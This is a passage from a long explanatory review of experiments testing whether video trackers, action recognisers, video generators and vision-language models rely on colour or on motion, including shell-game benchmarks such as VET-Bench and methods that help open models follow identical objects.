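The CV-RNN was inspired by binding by synchrony, a theory that the neuroscientist Wolf Singer and others have developed since the 1980s. Groups of neurons often fire in rhythm. According to the theory, neurons that respond to features of the same object fire at the same point in the cycle, and neurons that respond to another object fire at a different point. In the CV-RNN, a unit's phase represents this timing. Supporters of the theory cite experiments such as a 1997 study, which found that synchrony in the visual cortex correlated with perception when the two eyes saw conflicting images.

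Critics accept that neurons synchronise but doubt that the brain binds features this way. Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued in 1999 that gamma-range synchrony (above about 30 cycles per second) is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding. Pieter Roelfsema, a co-author of the 1997 experiment, argued in 2023 that neurons group an object's features by firing more strongly, and don't need to oscillate or synchronise. Supporters reply that recent evidence still suggests synchronised activity is useful.

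InT is closer to Roelfsema's view, because it marks the target with stronger activity instead of a separate phase. Comparing InT with the CV-RNN is therefore also a rough comparison of the two theories as ways to build a tracker, and the missing mask control matters here too. Even if the CV-RNN won a fair comparison, that would show only that synchrony can work for tracking, not that brains use it. Muzellec and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept that doesn't necessarily favour binding by synchrony over other theories.

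The CV-RNN yields two predictions that neuroscientists could test with electrical recordings from the brain. When a person or animal loses the target, the neurons representing it should shift their phase, as the CV-RNN's units do when its answer is wrong. When a distractor covers the target, the activity of the neurons representing the distractor should weaken.

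## Does the same reliance appear in natural video?

At least some trackers use colour to follow objects in real footage. The clearest evidence is that TransT, a leading tracker of 2021, lost more than 40% of its score when Linsley and colleagues inverted the colours. Nobody seems to have published the same test on newer trackers. Networks that name actions or generate video also tend to rely more on appearance than on motion, but neither task requires following one object among others.

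### Inverting the colours of real footage

TransT starts with a picture of the target and searches each later frame for pixels that match it. Linsley and colleagues tested it on GOT-10k, which has about 10,000 clips of more than 560 kinds of moving object. The score is the average overlap between the tracker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes cover.

The researchers then inverted the colours of the frames, as in a photographic negative, but left the picture of the target unchanged. In one version they inverted every frame, and in another only randomly chosen frames. A third version kept the ordinary colours but hid parts of the scene behind patches of scrambled pixels. They also tested TransT with their recurrent motion circuit, InT, added.

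| Tracker | Ordinary video | All frames inverted | Random frames inverted | Scrambled patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | 72.3 | 40.7 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| TransT with InT, trained on eight-frame sequences | 72.2 | 43.1 | 62.5 | 56.9 |
| TransT with InT, trained on single frames | 70.0 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 25.4 |

The objects moved exactly as before, so a tracker that used only motion should have kept its score. But inversion changes brightness as well as hue, so a white swan on dark water becomes a dark bird on pale water. A network trained on ordinary photographs may be worse at detecting objects in such a scene, which could explain part of the loss, as with FeatureTracker's unfamiliar colours.

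The InT circuit made almost no difference on ordinary video, added 2.4 points when every frame was inverted, and added 5.0 points when frames were inverted at random. If both trackers had handled each frame separately, their scores with random inversions would have been a weighted average of their scores on ordinary and inverted frames, and InT could have added at most 2.4 points. The tracker with InT must therefore have carried something useful from the ordinary frames into the inverted ones, probably the target's position.

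The circuit achieved this only with suitable training. After training on single frames, the same design scored 37.8 with random inversions, hardly better than with every frame inverted. It had the connections needed to link frames, but single-frame training hadn't trained it to use them.

A more precise experiment would recolour only the target. Several collections of real video include a mask for each object, so researchers could change the target's colour halfway through a clip. In a control version, they would change a distractor's colour instead. Both versions would look equally odd, but a tracker that relied on the target's colour should do worse when the target changed than when the distractor did.

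Natural changes in lighting are a poor substitute for such a test. LaSOT, another tracking collection, labels each video with the kinds of difficulty it contains. Among its 280 test videos, *SAMITE* (2025) counts 47 in which the light on the target changes and 100 in which the nearby background resembles the target. But the counts for the twelve labels it lists add up to 1,570, so the average video has more than five of them. A tracker that does badly when the light changes may be doing so because of something else in the same video.

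### What newer trackers do

Many recent trackers build on Meta's SAM 2, which compares each frame with a memory of up to seven earlier ones. According to *SAM2MOT* (2025), this memory reflects both what the target looks like and where it was, so the design alone does not show which matters more.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SAMURAI*, argue that SAM 2 tends to put similar appearance ahead of consistent movement, especially in crowded scenes. They illustrate this with examples of failure instead of changing the target's colour. Their remedy is to add motion by hand. SAM 2 proposes several outlines for the target in each frame, scores them and keeps the best. SAMURAI also predicts a box from the target's recent position, size and speed, and chooses the outline with the highest value of

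α × overlap with the predicted box + (1 − α) × SAM 2's score,

where α is the weight given to motion. Suppose α is 0.2, and SAM 2 gives a distractor 0.9 and the target 0.8. The distractor overlaps the predicted box by 0.1 and the target by 0.7. SAM 2 alone would choose the distractor, but the combined scores are 0.74 for the distractor and 0.78 for the target.

SAMURAI uses SAM 2 without retraining it, but it also changes which frames the memory keeps. *Segment Anything with Motion, Geometry, and Semantic Adaptation* (2026) compares SAMURAI with SAM 2.1, an updated version of SAM 2, on drone videos grouped by linear and nonlinear motion. SAMURAI scored 4.1 points higher in one group and 0.6 points higher in the other. If the predicted boxes produced these gains, SAM 2 had left some useful motion information unused. This is weaker evidence of reliance on colour than a fall in accuracy after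 a colour change would be.

The largest version of SAMURAI scores 81.7 on ordinary GOT-10k videos, above both published scores for TransT (67.1 and 72.3, depending on the training data). These scores don't show how well SAMURAI would track objects if the colours were inverted.

*SAM3Dual* (2026), which describes a tracker based on SAM 2's successor, reports that it still confuses the target with nearby look-alikes and can lose a target that disappears and returns somewhere else. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025) reports that SAM 2 and its variants struggle when an object's appearance is transformed. We would expect these failures from trackers that depend on appearance, but look-alikes and long absences also make tracking by motion harder.

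Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, came closer to testing reliance directly. They let SAM 2 process a video normally, then at one frame replaced its stored map of the target with the map of an object from another video. On DAVIS, a standard collection, the score fell from 0.926 to 0.182 out of 1. On MOSEv2, another collection, they made the swap just as the target reappeared after at least five frames out of sight, and the score fell from 0.459 to zero.

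SAM 2 therefore needs the right memory, but the substitute memory had both the wrong appearance and the wrong position for the target. Researchers could separate these effects by taking the substitute from a recoloured copy of the same video, so that the stored position would be correct and only the colours would be wrong.

#### Trackers that learn to combine both

Other trackers follow single points, such as a spot on someone's sleeve. Many of them compare the point's appearance with every location in each frame and use motion only to refine the result. *TAPNext* (Zholus, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) removed this procedure and let the network learn its own from 500,000 computer-generated videos.

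Zholus and colleagues then mapped which parts of the image the network's attention heads used. Some heads responded to places that looked like the point, some to the area around its coordinates, and others to groups of pixels that moved together. The network seems to have learned to use appearance, position and motion, but these maps don't show how much its answers depend on each. Switching off one kind of head at a time or inverting the colours would be more informative. The paper does not report a colour-inversion test, and none seems to have been published for SAM 2 or its variants either.

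*Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* gives a better idea of how much motion can contribute in real footage. The table compares a tracker that uses only appearance features with one that also uses motion features from a video generator. Scores are out of 100.

| Videos | Appearance only | Appearance and motion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary real video (DAVIS) | 75.7 | 77.6 |
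| Real video with look-alikes | 60.7 | 66.0 |
| Two identical computer-made balls | 55.1 | 90.2 |

Motion features added 1.9 points in ordinary video, 5.3 when real objects looked alike and 35.1 when they were identical, so a tracker can do well on an ordinary benchmark while making little use of motion. The motion features probably weren't just another description of appearance, because they worked best on frames with so much added noise that the appearance features almost stopped working. The results show which information is useful for tracking, but the researchers set the balance between the two kinds of feature themselves, and a network that learns the task from examples may settle on a different one.

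### Recognising actions in moving noise

A network that recognises actions gives one answer for the whole clip. It doesn't have to distinguish between people, and the setting or equipment may reveal the action before anyone moves. So if it relies on appearance, that doesn't show how it would track an object. Testing such networks can still help show whether training on real video teaches a network to use motion when appearance is missing.

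Researchers can remove appearance from a video using optical flow, the map of movement between frames. They start with a frame of random pixels and shift those pixels the way the real scene moved. If an arm moves three pixels to the right, the noise in its place does the same, while the noise around it stays still. Repeating this for every frame produces a video in which any single frame looks like random noise, but an arm-shaped patch appears to move when the video plays.

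This removes colour and texture but leaves some trace of shape, because the edge between moving and still noise follows the arm's outline. In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) therefore made a harder version with 500 dots on a black background. The dots also move with the scene, but each one lasts only eight frames before another appears at a random place, and this flickering makes the outline harder to see.

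Kumar and Giese showed 22 people four labelled clips of each of five actions, including push-ups and lunges. The participants then classified 75 ordinary clips, followed by noise and dot versions of the same clips. The networks also trained only on ordinary video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 20%.

| Viewer | Ordinary video | Dense noise | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|
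| People | 99 | 84 | 79 |
| MViTv2 | 100 | 27 | 21 |
| I3D | 95 | 34 | 23 |
| Two-stream network | 95 | 68 | 64 |
| Two-stream network without its coherence gate | 96 | 61 | 33 |
| Appearance stream only | 96 | 25 | 20 |
| Motion stream only | 77 | 68 | 61 |

MViTv2, one of the networks that failed to recognise basketball players in new jerseys, was perfect on ordinary video but little better than chance on video without appearance cues. Kumar and Giese's two-stream network did much better without those cues. One of its streams receives ordinary frames, and the other receives optical flow calculated by a separate algorithm.

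A filter called the coherence gate removes movement that doesn't match its surroundings. For each pixel, it represents the directions of movement in the surrounding 9 by 9 block as arrows of length 1, written nᵢ, and calculates the length of their average:

c = |(n₁ + n₂ + … + n₈₁) / 81|.

If all the arrows point the same way, c is 1. If three quarters point right and one quarter left, c is about 0.5. The gate blocks movement when c is below 0.3 and lets through more of it as c rises. Neighbouring parts of a moving arm usually pass, while the background's flickering dots mostly don't.

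Kumar and Giese ran ablations, removing parts of the network to see what each contributed. Without the motion stream, accuracy fell to about chance on the dots and slightly above it on the noise. Without the appearance stream, the network did almost as well as the full network on both but dropped to 77 per cent on ordinary video. Removing only the gate lowered accuracy by 8 points with noise and 31 with dots. On ordinary video, the appearance stream alone scored 96 per cent and the full network 95, so that test did not show that the full network could also recognise actions by motion.

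The network succeeds partly because of its design. Kumar and Giese added the gate to suppress flickering dots, although they did not adjust its settings on the dot videos. The comparison with people is also uneven. People had already seen the ordinary version of every clip, so they might have recognised some individual clips by their movement. They could also watch each test clip on a loop for up to 30 seconds.

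The other networks may have failed because they couldn't extract movement from noise, rather than because they had learned to ignore motion. Every frame of noise is unlike anything in their training videos. Kumar and Giese cite earlier work in which such videos remained difficult even for networks trained directly on them, so habits learned from ordinary video can't fully explain that difficulty.

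#### The same test in monkeys

In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) used similar noise videos to compare networks with the brains of two macaque monkeys. They recorded activity at 131 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, best known for recognising objects. The monkeys kept their eyes still while watching 300-millisecond videos.

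The researchers trained a decoder, a small program that reads information from recorded activity, to identify an object's direction of motion from the monkeys' responses to ordinary videos. The decoder could still identify the direction from their responses to noise videos with the same movement. Decoders trained in the same way on networks' internal activity fell to chance on the noise videos, even for the video networks, which had done better than still-image networks on ordinary videos.

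Direction of movement is more relevant to tracking than the name of an action, but this experiment didn't require the monkeys or the networks to distinguish one object from others. A decoder can also fail because information has changed form. The networks might represent rightward movement differently in ordinary video and in noise, in which case a decoder trained on noise could still find it. The monkeys' responses represented direction similarly enough in both for one decoder to work. The monkeys' brains may also contain information about direction that the animals don't use when following an object.

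### Colour against velocity in generated video

A video generator produces new frames instead of answering a question about existing ones. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested which properties such a model preserves when it continues a video. Unlike FeatureTracker, the experiment deliberately puts cues in conflict.

The researchers trained small generators from scratch on computer-made videos of simple shapes moving at constant speed. Each experiment compared two of four properties: colour, size, velocity and shape. To compare colour with shape, for example, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. They then gave the model the first three frames of a video with a blue ball or a red square. The correct continuation would keep both colour and shape, but in all 1,400 test cases the model kept the colour and changed the shape,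 turning blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls.

Colour also prevailed over size, in all 202 test cases, and over velocity. Size prevailed over velocity and shape, and velocity over shape. The six comparisons are consistent with the ranking that Kang and colleagues give:

colour > size > velocity > shape.

To illustrate the velocity result, suppose all the red balls in training are slow and all the blue ones are fast. The model then sees three frames of a fast red ball. If it keeps the ball red but slows it down, it relies on colour rather than the movement it has just seen to predict speed, because changing only the ball's colour makes the predicted speed wrong.

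The ranking may depend on the values that Kang and colleagues chose. The fast objects moved four times as fast as the slow ones, while the large ones were twice the size of the small ones, and neither difference can be measured on the same scale as the one between red and blue. The generators also worked on video compressed by a separate network, which had learned from images and video to preserve appearance well. This may have made colour easier to use. The ranking isn't absolute, because Kang and colleagues report some success with new combinations of colour and size.

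These videos had only one moving object, so the model could not follow the wrong one, which is an error a tracker can make. A generator that gives a red ball the wrong speed might still distinguish between two red balls.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of colour and velocity with current video generators. The nearest recent work, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests whether six such generators can learn how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Before further training, none produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. After training on 5,206 computer-made videos, all six correctly made the lamp swing most when the shaking matched its natural rhythm. When given two seconds of earlier movement, five also reproduced the subtler effect that wider swings take slightly longer.

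One of these models, Wan, followed the correct motion fairly closely even for objects absent from its training, such as a birdcage and a plant basket. A current generator can therefore learn movement that isn't tied to one familiar appearance, at least with suitable training and information about how the ceiling moves. But good appearance did not guarantee accurate movement, since two other models, Cosmos and Hunyuan, scored better than Wan on a measure of appearance but made larger errors in the object's position.

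Li and colleagues' lamps would suit a test in which colour and movement predict different outcomes, though they did not run one. Researchers could train a video model on red lamps that always swing slowly and blue lamps that always swing quickly, then give it a two-second clip of a red lamp swinging quickly. If the lamp slowed down in the generated frames, the model would have relied on colour over the motion in the clip.

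## Can current vision-language models follow identical objects?

Some vision-language models can now follow identical objects through short videos. In March 2026, none of the existing models that Liu and Lee tested could do this. Most open models, whose weights anyone can download, still can't without special training or an added tracker.

PathTracker tested smaller networks on identical dots in 2021, but the usual test for vision-language models is the shell game. Someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles the cups, and the viewer has to say where the ball ends up.

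### An audit of real shell games

The Perception Test is a set of real videos for testing video models. Its test set has 3,525 videos, including 189 of cup games. Liu and Lee checked these clips and found that many could be solved without tracking. In some, the cups looked different from one another, so a model could find the right one in the final frame. In others, the cups were transparent, and two clips ended with leftover frames of someone lifting the cups.

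After removing such clips, Liu and Lee had 107 left. Gemini 3 Pro answered 36 per cent of these correctly. On the 65 clips with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31 per cent, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

Liu and Lee contrast these scores with Gemini's 80 per cent on "the full dataset". That figure presumably covers other kinds of question too, because Gemini can't have scored more than 64 per cent on the 189 cup games with one question each. It got 39 of the 107 remaining clips right, and 64 per cent assumes a perfect score on the other 82. The audit shows that Gemini failed when the cups were identical, but the fall from 80 to 36 per cent doesn't measure how much distinctive cups had helped it.

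The real clips also have a viewpoint problem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Ask About the Right Moment* that the correct answers count positions from the left of the person moving the cups. That person faces the camera in 73 of the 107 videos, sits on the camera's side in 19, and is side-on in the rest. With three cups and the ball equally likely to end under each, a model that tracked the ball perfectly but always answered from the camera's viewpoint would be right in a third of the 73 videos and all of the 19, or about 47 per cent of the two groups together. Low scores on these clips may therefore come partly from confusing left and right.

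### VET-Bench

Liu and Lee built a synthetic test, VET-Bench, that avoids both problems. It has 50 videos of a ball under identical cups and 50 of a playing card that turns face down among identical cards. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and shows five swaps among three objects. Following the rule described earlier, the objects move less than half the smallest gap between them from one frame to the next. Each swap takes two seconds, so even a model that samples one frame per second receives enough frames to follow it. Once the ball or card is hidden, no single frame shows where it is or which objects are changing places.

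All the existing models scored close to 33 per cent. With 50 videos of each kind, guessing would usually produce a score between 20 and 46 per cent, so the differences between these models mean little.

Most models were nearly perfect when the cups didn't move, but their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. They did no better than chance even with two cups, where they only needed to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even. When nothing moved, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash often described a series of swaps that had not happened if asked where the ball was at the end, though they were nearly always right about where it was at the start.

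The models' written explanations suggest where they went wrong. Kimi-K2.5, for example, wrote that the cups had returned to their original positions. The final frame looks that way because three identical cups occupy the same three places as before. Gemini 3 Pro listed the swaps one by one and updated the ball's position correctly after each, but often named the wrong pair of cups.

### Perceiving the swaps

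Gemini's mistakes suggest that the models could work out the effect of a swap but couldn't tell which swap had happened. Liu and Lee found further evidence in VideoReasonBench, an earlier test in which arrows on the video mark each swap. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56 per cent on that test but near chance on VET-Bench.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*. Their benchmark, VSTAT, has 1,500 questions about 834 synthetic and real clips, such as how many pages someone turned or where a marked cube ended up. People scored 90.5 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4 per cent, only modestly more than it would have got by always giving the most common answer to each kind of question.

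For a few simple tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced the video with a written description of every frame and event. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved these tasks perfectly from the descriptions, but its accuracy on the videos was near chance. Slowing the videos so that each event lasted more frames helped only slightly, so skipped frames weren't the main reason the models failed. Gemini also did no better with more reasoning, scoring 43.9 per cent at a high setting and 44.4 per cent at a low one.

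Chess results show a similar gap between text and images. In *MET-Bench* (2025), models had to track the pieces during a game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.1 per cent when it received the moves as text and 70.2 per cent when it received them as images. A baseline using the starting position scored 74.9 per cent, so the images were of little use to the model.

### Why long games are hard

Even a model that perceives every swap has to combine the swaps in the right order. Suppose the ball is under the left cup. If the left and middle cups swap, and then the middle and right cups swap, the ball ends up on the right. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle.

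A video of identical objects amounts to a chain of permutations, or rearrangements, one for each step between frames. Liu and Lee considered videos of any length with at least five identical objects, whose positions a program can read from each frame. They proved that deciding whether every object ends up where it started is complete for a class of problems called NC¹, which means that it is as hard as any other problem in that class.

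Circuits can solve NC¹ problems if their number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. For instance, a circuit could combine a sequence of swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This would take ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million.

A transformer has the same number of layers however long the video is. Earlier researchers showed that a transformer that answers in one step can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class whose circuits also have a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹. If they are right, no transformer that answers in one step can follow five identical objects through videos of every length. A transformer can avoid this limit by writing down intermediate steps, because it runs again for each new piece of text and can build on what it has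 already written.

When the cups look different, a model doesn't need to follow the right one from frame to frame, because it can search for it in the last frame. This kind of visual search is easy for current models. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,250 people and found that both searched efficiently when the target had a unique colour.

The theorem can't explain the failures on VET-Bench, which has only three objects. Chains of permutations of up to four objects reduce to simpler counting problems, which circuits can solve without needing more layers for longer videos. Even with five objects, a transformer of fixed depth may handle videos up to a certain length. Success on short videos therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, and failure after one swap must have another cause, such as not perceiving the swap.

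The number of layers can still matter in practice, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on games with up to 30 swaps and used a simple readout to look for the ball's position in each layer. With roughly every two additional swaps, the position first became readable about one attention layer deeper, so the layers ran out after about ten swaps. These games had three shells, so the model had learned a less efficient method than the theory allows.

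### Closed models that solve the game

By October 2026, some closed models could solve VET-Bench. The table combines results from Yang and colleagues with results that Ye and colleagues published in November. All scores are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would get about 33%.

| Model | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | Real cup games (107 clips) | Cups, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
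| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 34 | 40 | 36.4 | – |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94 | 96 | 68.2 | – |
| GPT-6.1, with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 38 | – | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 100 | – | 34 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | – | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 92 | – | 78 |

The VET-Bench and Perception Test videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so the model might have memorised some answers. To check this, Yang and colleagues made 56 new card videos, and GPT-6.1 got all of them right. They also mirrored the real cup-game videos left to right. On the 103 clips that still had a correct option after mirroring, GPT-6.1 scored 91.3 per cent, compared with 92.2 on the originals. Mirroring changed the correct answer in 56 clips, and the model kept its old answer in only four of them, far fewer than if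 it had memorised the answers.

GPT-6 Sol scored no better than chance when it answered directly, but 84 and 92 per cent when it could reason first. Models vary widely in how much reasoning they need. On the real cup games, GPT-5.5 used an average of 2,740 tokens (short pieces of text) before answering, while GPT-6.1 used 125 and was more accurate.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee success in longer games. Claude Opus 5.5 fell to chance on videos with 16 swaps. GPT-6 Sol scored 78 per cent on those videos, but 97 per cent on 50-swap games from MET-Bench, where each swap is shown as a single image. The model could evidently work out the result of a long series of swaps, so its errors on the 16-swap videos probably came from misperceiving the movement.

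A model that succeeds at shell games isn't necessarily reliable at following objects in general. *TOC-Bench* (2026) contains questions about objects in real videos, including how often they disappear and the order of events. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 scored 52.5 per cent on these questions, compared with 30.3 per cent for guessing.

Open models lag behind on ordinary tracking as well. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models locate objects in single frames and how well they track one object through a video. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.5 out of 100 for locating objects, more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 69.3. For tracking, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 24.4, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

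### Three ways to help open models

Yang and colleagues report that open models from eight families scored between 22 and 40 per cent on VET-Bench. Some of these models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Adding trajectories, an external tracker or recurrence does raise open models' scores.

| Method | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | Real cup games | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
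|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory training (Molmo2) | 92 | 90 | 32.7 | 70 | 33 |
| External tracker (Track, Then Bind) | 100 | 100 | 52.3 | 83 | – |
| Training without added recurrence (Qwen3.5-4B) | 100 | 100 | – | 37 | 38 |
| Training with added recurrence (RecurrentVLM) | 100 | 100 | – | 91 | 99 |

#### Writing down the path

Molmo2, an open model, could already list an object's coordinates every half second when asked to track it. But when asked where a card ended up, it answered without listing coordinates and did little better than chance. Liu and Lee taught it to write the coordinates first and then answer.

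The model was trained on 300 text examples and no video. Each example contained an invented path followed by the correct answer. The model was trained to predict only the answer, so it learned to read it from the last position in the path. Training took three minutes on one graphics processor. In an example from the Liu and Lee project page, a card's horizontal position goes from 500, in the middle, to 750, back to 500 and then to 750 again, and the model answers "right".

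The remaining errors are usually sudden jumps in the path, when the model confuses one identical object with another. On the real cup games, the trained model fell back to chance. Real hands and cups may be harder to follow, but the viewpoint could also be a cause, because a model that reads left or right from the last coordinate gives the position from the camera's viewpoint.

Liu and Lee had first tried to train another model on the correct answers alone, but it learned nothing useful after 60 passes through 500 videos. They present this as evidence that models need intermediate steps. However, Ye and colleagues later showed that a model can learn to give the answer directly for short games if its training includes the ball's position throughout the video.

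#### Adding an external tracker

Yang and colleagues' method, *Track, Then Bind*, divides the work between a vision-language model and SAM 2.1, the tracker described earlier. The vision-language model first identifies the cups, and SAM 2.1 follows each one and gives it a number. The vision-language model then determines which numbered cup the ball is under just after someone hides it. A program describes in words where each numbered cup ends up, and the vision-language model works out the final answer from this description without the video.

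This method solved VET-Bench with no extra training. SAM 2 can confuse identical objects that are close together, but the objects in VET-Bench stay apart, and the tracker processed these videos at their full 30 frames per second. On the real cup games, the method raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 35.5 to 52.3 per cent.

When Yang and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B where the ball was at the end instead of just after it was hidden, accuracy on the cup videos fell from 100 to 28 per cent, even though the tracks were the same. In another test, they gave the model the correct description of the tracks but also showed it the video again, and it scored 38 per cent. It apparently relied on its own misreading of the shuffle more than on the tracker's result.

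The external tracker hurts the performance of a model that can already follow the cups. GPT-6.1 scored 92.5 per cent on the real cup games by itself and 71.0 per cent with the tracker. The score fell mostly because the system chose the wrong cup or lost track of one.

#### Adding recurrence

RecurrentVLM, which Ye and colleagues developed from Qwen3.5-4B, answers without writing down any steps. When it processes a new frame, its attention layer draws on the layer's outputs for earlier frames, whereas an ordinary attention layer draws on its inputs for those frames. The layer can therefore combine the latest swap with its previous result, so the model doesn't need another layer for each new swap.

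Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B without this change, using the same videos and labels. Both versions solved VET-Bench, but only RecurrentVLM remained accurate on longer games. The training videos had at most 8 cup swaps or 30 shell swaps, yet RecurrentVLM scored 91 per cent with 16 cup swaps and 84 per cent with 100 shell swaps. In another experiment, with three or five cups and up to three balls, it scored at least 87 per cent after 50 swaps, while the unmodified version scored at most 44 per cent.

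The training labels gave the ball's position every quarter of a second in the video. Without them, RecurrentVLM stayed near chance, so it needed both recurrence and the extra supervision. Both versions of Qwen3.5-4B received the same labels, so this experiment separates the effects of recurrence and supervision more clearly than the comparison of InT with the CV-RNN did.

Qwen3.5-4B already has 24 recurrent layers, but their updates can't represent permutations in general, so this kind of recurrence isn't enough. Fujii and Yamakita studied the same problem in a recurrent network called Mamba-3 (*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, 2026). They gave it sequences of 64 swaps among five objects and asked which of the 120 possible arrangements resulted. With one block of layers, the standard network was right 0.8 per cent of the time, no better than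 guessing. With four blocks, it was right 52.9 per cent of the time. A single block scored 100 per cent after they changed it so that the order of the updates could affect the result.

However, when Ye and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen3.5-4B on the whole Perception Test, RecurrentVLM scored lower than the ordinary version, at 76.7 per cent against 78.5. RecurrentVLM was better at identifying the state of things after an action but worse at recalling the order of events, probably because it overwrites older information as it updates its memory.

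### Which cue do these models use when colours differ?

A model that follows identical cups can track objects without colour. It may still use colour when the cups look different, as Program C does with the two crossing dots. GPT-6.1's perfect score on VET-Bench does not rule out that it does the same.

No published test seems to change only the colours of moving objects and measure how a vision-language model's tracking changes. The closest experiment uses still images. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) asked models to trace strings in a picture, and changed only the strings' appearance, not their shapes or connections. They concluded that the models use appearance to work out the structure. Tracing a string resembles following a path, but the whole string is visible at once, so a model doesn't have to link positions over time.

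Another test plays videos backwards, which changes the motion but keeps every frame and colour. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) includes 1,350 questions whose correct answer changes when the video is reversed, for example from "left" to "right". Qwen3-VL-4B gave the same answer to both versions 46 per cent of the time, and three other small open models did so 42 to 47 per cent of the time. The models were therefore often insensitive to the direction of events, but this doesn't show that they were using colour instead.

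VET-Bench would be a good starting point for a direct test, because Liu and Lee's program can vary the objects' colours. Suppose the ball is under a red cup on the left, with a blue cup in the middle and a green one on the right. Before the shuffle, while the cups are still, the red and blue cups could gradually exchange colours, so that the left cup, with the ball still under it, becomes blue. In a control version, the blue and green cups would exchange colours instead, leaving the ball's cup red. A model that relied on the colour of the ball's cup should make more mistakes in the first version than in the control. If GPT-6.1 made more mistakes in the first version, a general inability to track by motion could not be the reason, because it had a perfect score with identical cups.

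A simpler experiment could use GPT-6 Sol without reasoning, which scores close to chance when the cups are identical. Researchers could give each cup its own unchanging colour and keep the movements the same. If the model's accuracy rose well above chance, the colours would explain the improvement.
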